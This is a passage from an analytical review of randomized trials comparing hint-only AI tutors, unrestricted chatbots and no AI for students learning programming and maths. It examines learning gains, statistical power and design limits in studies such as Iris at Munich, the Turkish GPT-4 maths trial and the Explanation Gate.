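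*Iris* (Bassner, Frankford and Krusche, 2024) describes how the first version of the tutor handled a question. An LLM rated the question's relevance from 1 to 10, and the tutor asked the student to rephrase anything rated below 5. The LLM then chose which of the student's files to read and drafted a reply. It was instructed to offer a single clue or ask a question in return, without giving code, pseudocode or concrete steps. Finally, it checked its draft against these rules and cut back the help if necessary. The model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, tended to give away solutions regardless of its instructions.

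*An AI-driven virtual tutor for computer science education*, a later description of Iris from the Technical University of Munich, lists four levels of increasing help: hints that point to particular lines, guiding questions, general advice on strategy, and examples of a similar pattern. Iris has no bottom-out hint. For the largest-number function, it might first point to the line before the loop and, at the last level, show something like the alphabetical-name example.

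*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) reports a trial in which Bassner and a different group of colleagues randomly assigned students in a first programming course to Iris, ChatGPT or no AI. The students had 90 minutes to write a Java program that adds up numbers using several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. The group without AI could still use ordinary web resources. All the students took a knowledge test before and after the exercise.

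The table combines figures from Iris' *Study Results*, a page by the tutor's developers, with the knowledge gains that Contractor and Reyes calculated.

| | Iris (91 students) | ChatGPT (88) | No AI (96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average exercise score | 57.5% | 71.8% | 29.9% |
| Knowledge gain compared with no AI | −0.07 SD | −0.01 SD | |
| Frustration | 3.21 | 3.13 | 4.09 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 2.82 | 2.64 | 2.42 |
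| Ease of use | 3.97 | 4.36 | |

Students using Iris scored 0.76 SD higher on the exercise than students with no AI, and students using ChatGPT scored 1.10 SD higher. All three groups improved by about the same amount on the knowledge test, and they also showed no clear difference on a test of code comprehension.

Surprisingly, the students with no AI learned as much as the others, even though they averaged only 30% on the exercise and found it the most frustrating. This doesn't fit well with the idea that students learn only when their efforts succeed. But this group may have learned the concepts from the web pages they read while they were stuck, and a test of writing threaded programs might have given a different result.

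The developers also point out that Iris scores were spread across the whole range, while ChatGPT scores bunched near the top. They take this as a sign that Iris still left struggling students with a problem to work on. But the ChatGPT group was more divided than this suggests. Its scores averaged 72 out of 100 with an SD of 40, close to the maximum of 45 for that average, which occurs only if everyone scores 0 or 100. Most of the group must have done very well, and a sizeable minority must have got almost nothing, even with a chatbot that would write the program.

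### How large a difference the trial could miss

The smallest difference that a trial with n students in each group has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / n)

standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80%. With 90 students per group, the result is 2.8 × 0.149, or about 0.42 SD.

A trial of this size would detect a true 0.42 SD advantage for hints over solutions four times out of five, but a true 0.2 SD advantage only about one time in four. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller advantage, the trial would have needed about 390 students in each group, more than four times as many as it had.

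The same arithmetic gives a range of true effects that would be compatible with each result:

| Comparison | Estimated effect on knowledge | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Iris against no AI | −0.07 SD | −0.36 to +0.22 |
| ChatGPT against no AI | −0.01 SD | −0.30 to +0.28 |
| Iris against ChatGPT | −0.06 SD | −0.35 to +0.23 |

These ranges are approximate, because they assume that gains vary between students about as much as scores do.

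The trial is therefore good evidence against large effects in these conditions. It would almost certainly have detected a loss from ChatGPT as big as the 0.74 SD that Shen and Tamkin found, or a large advantage for Iris. Smaller effects remain possible in either direction. For example, the results are consistent with a loss of 0.2 SD from unrestricted AI, or with no loss.

The number of exclusions adds some uncertainty. The trial began with 452 students, and the researchers analyzed the 275 who remained after quality filters. If the 452 were split evenly, each group lost between 55 and 63 students. But the filters could still have removed different kinds of students from each group, such as those who gave up from one and those who rushed from another. The groups would then no longer be comparable, despite their similar sizes.

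The choice of test also matters. Shen and Tamkin found the widest gap on debugging questions. The Munich students answered questions about concepts and existing code, but they were not asked to write or repair a threaded program without help, which is closer to what a programming course teaches. The Munich trial also covered only one exercise and did not later test what students remembered.

### Motivation and the "comfort trap"

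Students with Iris reported clearly higher intrinsic motivation than students with no AI (0.55 SD), while the advantage for ChatGPT was smaller and not statistically significant (0.32 SD). The trial doesn't establish that hints motivate students more than solutions do, because the difference between the two tools (0.25 SD) could easily be due to chance. The developers nevertheless conclude that only Iris improves motivation.

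Students rated ChatGPT easier to use and its feedback more helpful. The gap was largest, at 0.63 SD, in their ratings of how well the tool had helped them solve problems in the exercise. The researchers call this a "comfort trap" because students liked ChatGPT better without learning more from it.

The students who used ChatGPT learned about as much as the others, got higher marks and found the work about as frustrating as the Iris group did. The word "trap" suggests that their comfort did them harm, but the learning measures don't show this. The university's own summary of the trial goes further and links the smoother progress with ChatGPT to "less learning", which the knowledge test does not support.

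The ratings are still a problem for hint-only tutors. Students in the trial had to use the tool they were given, but at home they can use either one, and these results give students who care about marks no reason to choose Iris.

### Maths practice in Turkey

The best evidence that a hint tutor can prevent a learning loss comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a study of nearly a thousand students in about 50 classes at one Turkish high school in autumn 2023. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design.

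Each class had four 90-minute sessions. The teacher reviewed a topic and solved an example on the board. Students then worked through practice problems before sitting an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam question tested the same idea as a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

The groups differed only in the help they had during practice. One had textbooks and notes. Another also had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, which was given the current problem and instructed to act as a tutor, but could give the answer. The third had a GPT-4 hint tutor, whose prompt contained the correct solution, common student mistakes, teachers' advice on how to respond to them, and instructions to give hints step by step without revealing the answer.

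In the table, the scores for the two AI groups are the average of the textbook group plus the estimated effect of the tool:

| | Textbook and notes | Plain chatbot | Hint tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with help (out of 100) | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam score, without help (out of 100) | 32 | 27 | 32 |
| Effect on the exam | | −0.19 SD | −0.01 SD |
| Plausible range | | −0.35 to −0.04 | −0.11 to +0.08 |

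In relative terms, the practice scores were 48% and 127% higher than with textbooks, and the exam score with the plain chatbot was 17% lower. That 17% is a fall of about 5 points on a hard exam, which is a small effect in standard deviations, but it is still evidence of harm after only a few hours of use.

The result for the hint tutor is much more precise than the one for Iris and rules out a gain of more than about 0.1 SD. Students with the hint tutor more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than students with a textbook. They believed the tutor had improved their exam scores, while students with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had done worse.

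Students with the plain chatbot most often asked, "What is the answer?" When the researchers put this question to the chatbot ten times for each problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Students may therefore have scored lower on the exam because they learned wrong methods, or because they copied and learned little.

Bastani and colleagues tried to separate the effect of copying from that of the chatbot's errors by comparing problems it often got wrong with problems it usually got right. The errors sharply lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam questions, so the researchers concluded that copying was the main cause of the exam losses. That seems the likelier explanation, but the analysis does not settle it. Where the chatbot made no errors, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, with a margin of about 5 points either way, so the true loss could have been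 zero.

It is also unclear why the hint tutor did better. Unlike the plain chatbot, it withheld answers and had correct solutions and teachers' notes to work from. The trial did not include a chatbot that had this material and gave full answers, so some of the tutor's 0.18 SD advantage on the exam could come from the material.

### Why the maths result may not carry over to code

The most obvious difference between the Turkish trial and a programming course today is that the trial's chatbot was unreliable. Students in Turkey practised more successfully with hints than with the plain chatbot, which suggests the chatbot was often wrong. In Munich, students did better with the plain chatbot than with hints. Current models solve beginners' programming exercises far more reliably than GPT-4 solved the Turkish maths problems, so a programming teacher can expect a result like Munich's, with higher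 homework marks for students who have unrestricted AI.

A wrong program also fails its tests within seconds, and the student has to respond, whereas a wrong answer copied onto a maths worksheet stays there until someone marks it. This could make copying less harmful in programming if students work out what the error means, but it could also just start the trial-and-error loop.

The exams also differ. The Turkish students were tested the same day on questions that closely resembled their practice problems, so working through those problems by hand was excellent preparation, which students missed if they copied the answers. Programming exams usually ask students to write a new program or fix an unfamiliar one. Practice on any single exercise probably matters less for such exams, and a difference between groups might take a whole term to appear.

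The classroom was also unusually well controlled, because a teacher and another staff member made sure students in the AI groups used only the assigned tool. Students may benefit less from a hint tutor in a course without this supervision.

Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), "We tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering." The trial measured short-term results at one school, at a time when chatbots were still new to students, according to the same article. A better tutor, or students with more experience of AI, could change the outcome in either direction.

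Despite these differences, the researchers worried about the same behavior in both subjects. "What is the answer?" is an executive request, much like those the Hamburg students sent when their Java programs failed. The results of the two trials are also compatible, since the loss of 0.19 SD in Turkey lies well within the plausible range for ChatGPT in Munich.

### Full solutions that students must explain

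*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* describes a way to make students think about code without withholding it, called the Explanation Gate. The AI writes the code, but students can't add it to their program until they have explained how it works. The trial that compared no AI with unrestricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a third group that used this gate.

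The 78 participants knew basic JavaScript and were mostly university students, with some recent coding bootcamp graduates. They had 90 minutes to build a course-selection web page in React, a JavaScript library they had never used professionally. In the gate group, inserting a block of at least two lines or 50 characters opened a window that asked the participant to explain the code's logic and how it handled "state updates" (changes to the data the program holds). A second model, GPT-4o, scored the explanation from 1 to 5. Participants who scored below 3 got guiding questions and had to try again.

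Students needed 2.4 attempts on average. Explanations were most often rejected for only restating the prompt or the names in the code.

After the 90 minutes, the researcher switched off the AI, planted a bug in each participant's program and gave them 30 minutes to find and fix it. The bug made a chosen course disappear when the user refreshed the page.

| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
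|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the finished program (out of 100) | 65 | 92 | 89 |
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Repaired the bug without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The gap between the two AI groups is 38 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain it, although the true gap could be anywhere from about 14 to 63 points. The gate added about 16 minutes, but students who used it still finished well before those who worked by hand. This is the strongest result for any restricted AI tool in programming, although the tool did not withhold code.

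The gain may not be as large for other bugs, because the gate gave participants a clue about this one. They repeatedly saw a question in its window about how the code handled state updates, and the bug was a faulty state update. Of the participants in the gate group who fixed it, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. A bug in a part of the program that the question did not cover would have been a fairer test.

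The comparison with the no-AI group is also uneven because each participant repaired their own program. The programs written by hand met fewer of the requirements and may have been shorter and easier to search. Because the groups are small, the similar success rates of 62% and 69% don't show that the gate removed all of the loss.

Within the unrestricted group, the six who repaired the bug had asked the AI an average of 4.2 questions about the code it generated, compared with 0.4 among the others. As in Shen and Tamkin's trial, some people made themselves explain the code they had been given, which the gate requires of everyone.

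This fits the theory that beginners can learn from full solutions if something makes them study the code. The trial does not show that explaining solutions works better than getting hints, because no group received hints. Students also may not put up with the gate for a whole term, since 72% of the group at first called it annoying or an obstacle, much as students disliked the prompts in iSnap.

### Limiting the amount of help or delaying it

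In the pilot at Delft University of Technology, Azimi compared 16 master's students who had an AI coach inside their programming notebooks with 17 who could use any AI they liked. The coach explained results and gave increasingly specific debugging hints, but never wrote code. Students with the coach could use up to 25 hints and 15 minutes of AI in each session, and had to write a short reflection at the end.

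The two groups scored equally on assignments and had similar gains on a ten-question test of data analysis concepts between the second and seventh weeks. With so few students, the similar gains don't rule out a large advantage for either group. The coach group became more confident, which is not necessarily good if they had not learned more.

Many students handled the quota badly. Some spent most of their hints on the first problems and had few left for the hardest ones. Others saved their hints and finished with most of them unused. A few admitted looking at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted AI, so the groups were not fully separate. That would tend to hide any difference between them.

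Azimi found that students with a deliberate strategy for using their hints got better assignment marks than those without one. Students in both groups who set themselves rules, such as writing a solution first and using AI only to check it, also got better marks. Azimi concludes that self-control matters more than the design of the tool. The marks fit that conclusion, but stronger students may be more likely to set themselves rules.

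Another option is to delay access to the AI. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment in which Fischer and colleagues had 334 university students in Berlin study two excerpts from an economics textbook. Some had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, some had it only after ten minutes of reading alone, and some had no AI. On an exam without AI, students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with the textbook alone. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 SD higher than the textbook-only group, a difference that could be due to chance.

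The result is weak evidence against making students struggle first. The difference between immediate and delayed access is 0.21 SD, but with about 110 students in each group, the margin of error is around 0.26 SD, so the two could be equally good. The task was also reading, so ten minutes without the tutor may have meant ten minutes with fewer explanations, whereas a programming student who tries an exercise alone is practising the skill that the exam tests.

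Two more experiments cover guided help in other subjects:

- Dai and colleagues gave 10th-grade physics students in China extra homework problems with AI-written hints for five weeks. In this group and in two others that could ask an AI for help, scores on the end-of-term exam were only 0.03 to 0.21 SD above those of students without AI, and none of the differences was statistically significant.
- In Sierra Leone, a trial with 1,423 students in 48 maths classes found a gain of 0.26 SD. Half of the classes used the Guided Learning mode of Google's Gemini chatbot in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks.

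The second result shows that an AI tutor can improve outcomes when it is part of regular lessons. But the trial had no group with unrestricted AI, so it can't show whether holding back answers contributed to the gain.

### Whether students relied less on AI

None of these trials provides good evidence on whether hint-only tutors make students rely less on AI. In the Turkish trial, students with the plain chatbot mostly asked for answers, while those with the hint tutor asked for help and tried the problems themselves. But messages to a tutor that refuses to give answers don't show what students would do with an ordinary chatbot.

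In 2024, the developers of Iris surveyed 121 students in three first programming courses who had sent Iris at least ten messages. Of these, 43% said they would find the exercises harder without Iris. For computer-based exams, 27% said they found them difficult without Iris, and 41% disagreed. The university takes the survey as a sign that Iris does not create over-reliance, but 27% of regular users is a sizeable minority. Students may find exercises harder without a tutor because it gives useful help or because they depend on it.

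In a 2025 randomized study, 33 students wrote a Java program that rearranges text so that it compresses better, using the hint-only tutor Iris, ChatGPT or no AI. The groups did not differ significantly in learning, speed or accuracy. In interviews, 70% of ChatGPT users spoke negatively about their reliance on AI, compared with 33% of Iris users, a difference of about four people given roughly 11 students per group. ChatGPT users may have worried more because they saw themselves copying, which would favour Iris, or just because they knew that people warn about unrestricted AI.

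In the same study, students in all three groups put finishing ahead of learning when they were under time pressure, which suggests a limit on what any tutor can do. Some students using Iris wanted more explicit hints, while others were glad that the hints weren't more explicit.

A trial could measure reliance by giving every student an unrestricted chatbot for a few weeks after the tutor ends and counting how often they ask for solutions before trying the problem themselves. None of the trials here did this. The closest evidence is the Delft students' accounts of what they did at home.

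### The trials side by side

| Trial | Design | Students | AI model or tool | Comparison | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, 2026 | Randomized, one 90-minute exercise | 275 in a first programming course | Iris; ChatGPT | Hints, unrestricted AI, no AI | Knowledge gains within 0.1 SD of each other |
| Munich, 2025 | Randomized, one exercise | 33 programming students | Iris; ChatGPT | Hints, unrestricted AI, no AI | No detectable difference |
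| Bastani and colleagues | Whole classes assigned to groups, four sessions | Nearly 1,000 in high school maths | GPT-4 | Hints with teachers' notes, unrestricted AI, no AI | Hints −0.01 SD; unrestricted AI −0.19 SD |
| Explanation Gate | Randomized, one session | 78 novices in web programming | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o as judge | Code after an explanation, unrestricted AI, no AI | Repaired the bug: 62%, 23% and 69% |
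| Azimi | Randomized, seven weeks | 33 master's students in data analysis | Hint coach; any AI the students chose | Hints with a quota, unrestricted AI | Similar gains on a concept test |
| Fischer and colleagues | Randomized, one laboratory session | 334 university students in economics | GPT-4 | Immediate AI, delayed AI, no AI | Immediate +0.34 SD; delayed +0.13 SD |
| Dai and colleagues | Randomized, five weeks | 83 in high school physics | LLM-written hints | Extra problems with hints, no AI | No detectable difference |
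| Sierra Leone | Whole classes randomized, eight weeks | 1,423 in school maths | Gemini, Guided Learning mode | Guided AI in lessons, no AI | +0.26 SD |

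## Experiments comparing one kind of hint with another

Instead of giving the full solution, a tutor can ask questions, describe the next step, show code for a similar problem, or release the program line by line as the student works out what each line should do. Most trials that compare these methods gave no group the full solution, so they can show whether the choice of method matters but not whether withholding the solution helps.

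### How specific a hint has to be

*Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices* also recorded how its 12 novices used the four levels of hints. They thought aloud while solving three data-analysis exercises in Python. Each request for help began with the most general hint, and students could press a button for more specific ones, up to the example code and the bottom-out hint.

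Experts judged the hints appropriate in 59 cases. Students made the right change after reading the example code in 35 of these, and after the bottom-out hint in 5 more. One student who had forgotten how to write a loop said the second hint, which was in plain words, described exactly where she was stuck. She went straight on to the example because she needed the syntax.

The same hint could also work for one student and fail for another. One hint told students to filter the data for women before counting personality types. One student reread the exercise, noticed the condition they had missed and fixed the program. Another, who had often asked for hints before reading the question, read the hint aloud and never went back to the exercise.

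Example code could also lead students to add new bugs. One student did so by copying `gender = row[0]` from an example without noticing the comment saying that the example assumed gender was in the first column.

Every student could reach every hint level, so the study shows which hints students used to get unstuck, but not which level teaches them the most. Finding that out would require giving different students different hints.

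### Questions or direct answers

*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) compared two styles of GPT-4o tutor in a first Python course at the University of Florida. The Socratic tutor was told to guide students using only questions, while the more direct tutor gave brief explanations but no complete solutions. Each style had two versions, one that could see the exercise and the student's current code and one that could see only the chat.

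The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to the four versions and analyzed data from 132 students. The students had a week to write a function that tests for prime numbers and to repair two faulty functions. All but four passed every test on all three exercises.

| | Direct, sees the code | Direct, sees only the chat | Socratic, sees the code | Socratic, sees only the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
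| Students | 37 | 32 | 30 | 33 |
| "Helped me complete the tasks" (1 to 5) | 4.27 | 4.16 | 3.53 | 4.12 |
| Messages per exercise | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 11.1 |
| Average message length, in characters | 81 | 126 | 54 | 69 |
| Fully explained the bug afterwards | 67% | 61% | 48% | 50% |

Students rated the Socratic tutor that could see their code as clearly the worst at helping them finish. This is surprising, because it had more information than the Socratic tutor that saw only the chat. Perhaps students tolerate questions from a tutor that needs to find out what they are doing, but are irritated by questions from one that can already see it. Eastwood and colleagues did not test this explanation. The four groups did not differ significantly in how stressful they found the tutor, how accurate they thought it was, or how well they thought it helped them understand the exercises.

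The comprehension question was about a function that adds up the numbers around one cell of a 10 × 10 grid. The faulty version tried to read rows and columns beyond the edge of the grid. After finishing, students had to explain again what was wrong and how they had fixed it. About 64% of students with a direct tutor gave a full explanation, compared with about 49% of those with a Socratic tutor. This 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the two styles may have worked equally well.

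The question is also a poor test of learning because it didn't require students to find a new bug. A student whose tutor had explained the bug only had to remember the explanation, while a student who had found it through the tutor's questions had to put it into words alone. The result is therefore weak evidence that direct hints teach more than questions, and no evidence of the reverse.

In a result that bears directly on reliance, 20 of the 132 students said they had used another chatbot during the exercises, although the study required them to use the assigned one. The share was 23% in the group with the lowest-rated tutor and 9% to 15% in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of these 20 students, 17 complained that the assigned tutor gave inadequate guidance, and 4 that it went in circles. The true number may be higher, because the students were reporting their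 own behavior and knew which tool they were meant to use.

### Two trials that disagree

Two other university trials asked whether Socratic help pays off later, and reached opposite conclusions.

In *To Tell or to Ask?*, Liding, Osmolovskiy and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 178 students in a first programming course at the Georgia Institute of Technology to receive either targeted or Socratic hints, over two semesters. Students given Socratic hints spent more time on the exercises, made more attempts, typed more and repeated the same errors more often. The researchers found no evidence that these students did better in the long term.

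Tran, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Pacing for Mastery*, tested three assistants, which they called fast, medium and slow, in introductory courses at the University of California, Irvine. The slow assistant, which was Socratic, significantly increased learning, especially among students with less prior knowledge. The fast one helped the more advanced students at first, but they forgot enough to cancel the gain. The medium one, which followed the kind of instructions teachers typically give a chatbot, produced no significant improvement.

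Liding and colleagues compared Socratic help with targeted hints, which already leave the student some work, while Tran and colleagues compared it with assistants that included a fast one, whose pace they liken to that of commercial AI tools. Questions could be better for learning than quick answers without being better than a good hint. This can't fully explain the results, because the Irvine medium assistant sounds much like an ordinary hint-only tutor, and only the slow assistant produced a significant gain. However, a significant result for one assistant and a non-significant one for another does not establish that the two differ.

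Sample size may explain more. If Liding and colleagues split their students evenly, their groups were about as large as those in the Munich trial, and the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 0.24 SD. It could therefore have missed a modest benefit from Socratic hints at Georgia Tech, or a benefit confined to weaker students, which averaging over the whole class would dilute.

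The timing of the tests probably does not explain the disagreement. Delayed tests favoured the slow assistant at Irvine, but Liding and colleagues also looked at long-term outcomes.

### What a Socratic tutor does when the student is wrong

Tutors described as "Socratic" respond to mistakes in quite different ways, and a later trial suggests that this matters. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 American adults who had failed to turn a word problem about a fence into an equation. They randomly split the participants into four equal groups, which each practised three such problems. After each attempt, the first group saw only the correct equation, the second also got a prepared explanation, and the third got both of these plus an LLM's explanation of their own mistake. The fourth group talked to a Socratic tutor based on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

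One problem concerned a yard with sides x and y, 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gap for a gate. The answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, then how the gate changed it, and then whether the gate took up the whole side. After the third question, the participant wrote the correct equation.

Participants who used this tutor eventually corrected 64% of their errors. When they later worked without help on harder versions of the practised problems, they scored 0.24 SD higher than participants who had received explanations. They also found the session less frustrating, although it took about 13 minutes instead of 7. The researchers had publicly predicted that the questions would not improve learning and would make the session feel more burdensome, so their expectations are less likely to have shaped the result.

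Three features of this tutor could account for its success:

- Participants had to try the problem before they could talk to it.
- It started the conversation itself after an error. Asher and colleagues point to a trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools, where students used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors.
- It stated the answer if the participant had not found it after six replies.

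By contrast, the Florida tutors waited for students to write, and their Socratic versions never gave the answer. The repeated errors at Georgia Tech suggest that many of the questions there did not lead students to a correction either. If questions help only when the student reaches a right answer, a tutor that keeps asking could have all the drawbacks of the method and few of its benefits.

Asher and colleagues found some support for this within the Socratic group, where participants scored about 0.4 SD higher on the later test for each error they had corrected. But people who are better at maths are likely both to correct more errors and to score higher, so the link doesn't show that the corrections caused the higher scores.

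The main result only just reached statistical significance, and the advantage did not extend to a problem that combined several skills or to the type of problem used for screening. Everyone did three problems, but the Socratic group got nearly twice as much time, a difference of six minutes. The others could have done almost three more problems in that time, and the trial didn't test whether that would have taught them as much. Participants took the test straight afterwards, and equations for fences are far simpler than programs.

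Among the other three groups, an explanation of the participant's own mistake was no better than a prepared one, and neither was reliably better than seeing the correct equation. This is some evidence that tailoring explanations to each student, which LLMs do easily, helps less than tutor designers hope.

### What students do after the tutor is gone

Researchers can test whether a tutor changes students' habits by replacing it with unrestricted AI. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, a study of a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland.

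In one experiment, students used one of two randomly assigned tutors based on GPT-5 during three lab sessions over six weeks. A Socratic tutor answered with open questions, while a prompt-refinement tutor tried to improve the students' own questions. The prompt-refinement tutor checked whether each message was clear and showed an intention to learn, for example by asking about a concept rather than for a solution. If a message failed either check, the tutor explained why and offered two better versions. It answered only after the student had sent an acceptable message.

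Students with the Socratic tutor did worse on the exercises than the other students in the first session, and equally well in the second and third. The groups learned about the same amount in the first two sessions. In the third, which 66 students attended, the Socratic group improved by 0.72 SD more from pre-test to post-test.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the Socratic group started the third session 0.52 SD behind and finished only 0.20 SD ahead, with a margin of error of about 0.45 SD on the final difference. Part of the group's larger gain may reflect the tendency of unusually low scores to move back towards the average. Only the third of the three sessions had a significant difference in learning.

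The more important evidence comes from the following three weeks, when students worked in teams of four on a project. They could use a version of the course chatbot without restrictions, and 52 of the students who had used a tutor chose to do so. The researchers grouped these students by the kind of request that stood out in their messages:

| What stood out in the student's requests | Had the Socratic tutor (29 students) | Had the prompt-refinement tutor (23 students) |
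|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot to write code | 14 | 11 |
| Asking in order to understand | 13 | 4 |
| Asking it to find or fix errors, in vaguer messages | 2 | 8 |

The overall difference between the groups is statistically significant. There was no such difference during the third lab session, when students still had their tutors. Brender and colleagues conclude that Socratic guidance affects how students later use AI by themselves.

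The table supports a narrower conclusion, that the groups differed only in the shares of students who stood out for asking to understand and for asking for repairs. The share who stood out for requesting code, the kind of reliance that most worries teachers of beginners, was 48% in both groups. Students who had spent six weeks with a tutor that never gave them code were therefore just as likely as the other group to ask for it once they could.

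Every group had used a tutor, so the Socratic tutor may have encouraged students to ask questions aimed at understanding, or the prompt-refinement tutor may have discouraged them. Only volunteers used the project chatbot, and they could also have used other chatbots that the researchers could not see. The participants were graduate students, who can often judge and adapt generated code, so asking for code may harm them less than it would harm beginners.

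Teams with more members who asked the AI questions in order to understand got higher grades in an oral exam about the project than teams with more members who asked it for repairs. As with Shen and Tamkin's six patterns, this does not show that the way students used the AI caused the difference, because they chose how to use it.

Students preferred the prompt-refinement tutor and thought they learned more from it, perhaps partly because it saved them effort. The tutor was meant to teach them to write better questions, but in the third session they pasted 17 of its 35 suggested questions back into the chat unchanged.

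### Lead-and-Reveal and its rivals

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, took a different approach. They assumed that students would go on using unrestricted AI, so they let the student have the program but required some work on it first. They designed seven ways of doing this:

| Technique | What the student does |
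|---|---|
| Guided-Write-Over | Types over each generated line while reading what it does |
| Solve-Code-Puzzle | Puts the shuffled lines of the program in order |
| Verify-and-Review | Finds and repairs three or four errors that an LLM has planted |
| Interactive-Pseudo-Code | Turns an outline into code, with hints if needed |
| Explain-Before-Usage | Answers questions about important parts of the code |
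| Lead-and-Reveal | Works out what each step must do, and then sees the line that does it |
| Trace-and-Predict | Steps through the running program and predicts the values of variables |

Lead-and-Reveal is the closest to a hint ladder. For the function that finds the largest number, it might ask what the program should remember before the loop begins. When the student chooses "the first number in the list", it shows the line `best = numbers[0]` and asks a question about the loop. By the end, the student has the whole program. Explain-Before-Usage works much like the Explanation Gate in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, except that it eventually gives the correct answer to a student who keeps failing.

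Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested all seven techniques on 82 data structures students, who were past the beginner stage. Each student did four exercises with one technique, or with a baseline that showed the code and an explanation at once, and then wrote two similar programs without AI. In a second experiment, 42 students used the baseline and improved versions of the two most promising techniques, one after another. They then filled in missing lines in programs of similar difficulty, again without AI.

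| | Code shown at once | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI, first experiment (out of 100) | 31.5 | 58.3 | 54.1 |
| Score without AI, second experiment (out of 100) | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Average time per exercise, second experiment | 8 min | 14 min | 21 min |

In the first experiment, Lead-and-Reveal led the baseline by 27 points, but with only about ten students per technique, the margin of error was about 28 points. The lead disappeared in the second experiment. The first result may have been due to chance. The tests also differed, and a student who has only read a program may find it easier to fill in a few missing lines than to write the whole program from scratch.

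These experiments are unusual because one group got full solutions and didn't have to study them. Even so, neither experiment clearly showed that making students work for the code improved what they could do without AI. This agrees with the Munich trial, in which students learned about as much with ChatGPT as with hints.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues still consider Lead-and-Reveal the most effective technique, mainly because it seemed to help students judge their own ability, and students who know what they can't do have a reason to practise. After each exercise in the second experiment, students rated how confident they were that they could write similar code without AI. These ratings had a correlation of 0.26 with their later scores after Lead-and-Reveal, compared with 0.16 after seeing the code at once. Only the 0.26 correlation was statistically significant, but with 42 students, the difference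 between the two could be due to chance.

The methods that students disliked were more clearly bad. Planted errors left students considerably more frustrated than the baseline did, and several said the errors confused them. Typing over finished code took about 1.7 times as long as the baseline. Some students found it tedious, and one called it "extremely annoying".

Lead-and-Reveal's questions led towards one particular program, so students who had a different solution in mind had to work out the AI's approach. One complained of "constantly guessing what the AI was doing". Cen and Sonkar also found this weakness in their simulated conversations.

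*How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, by Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues, tests a related idea with LeetCoach, a tutor that withholds solutions and makes students commit to a step before giving feedback. Nine novices and ten more advanced students solved one problem without AI, one with the tutor and a third without it. The novices did much better on the last problem than on the first, but practice alone may explain the improvement because the study had no comparison group and all three problems covered the same topic.

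### Changing the exercises and keeping the tutor

The largest of these trials randomly varied the order and difficulty of practice exercises, not the hints. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, describes a five-month Python course that ten high schools in Taipei ran in 2025. Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Half of the students got a fixed sequence of exercises that went from easy to hard within each module, while an algorithm chose each exercise for the other half.

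"Students usually don't know what they don't know," Chung told The Hechinger Report. A chatbot that waits for questions depends on students asking good ones, whereas an algorithm that chooses exercises can act on what they do. It works in a cycle:

1. It estimates the student's starting level, how far the student could get in the module, and how fast the student learns.
2. It simulates many possible sequences of exercises at four levels of difficulty and finds the one with the best predicted result.
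3. It gives the student the first exercise in that sequence.
4. It updates its estimates from how the student got on, and returns to step 2.

The fourth step uses an LLM to grade more finely than right or wrong. The LLM estimates how many of the student's attempts were serious, so an attempt that only adds spaces to a line doesn't count. It also scores the quality of the student's conversation with the chatbot, and asking for the answer earns a lower score than asking what a line means.

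At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person without devices. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 who enrolled, excluding those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or followed a different version of the programme. Students with the adaptive exercises scored 0.15 SD higher than the others (plausible range 0.02 to 0.28). The gain was 0.22 SD among beginners and practically zero among students who already knew some Python.

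This is one of the few results from a full-length programming course with an exam that AI could not affect. Chung and colleagues suggest that the gain equals six to nine months of schooling. That conversion uses general estimates of how much students learn in a school year, and is hard to interpret for a new subject that these students studied for only five months. The 0.15 SD gain in exam scores is small but useful, particularly since it required no extra teaching.

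Students with adaptive exercises also scored significantly higher on how they used the chatbot. An LLM rated the conversations from 1 to 10, giving higher marks for asking for explanations and lower marks for asking for answers. The chatbot followed the same rules for both groups, so the exercises must have changed how students asked for help. Whatever style of hint the chatbot gives, a beginner facing an exercise far beyond them has little to ask for except the solution.

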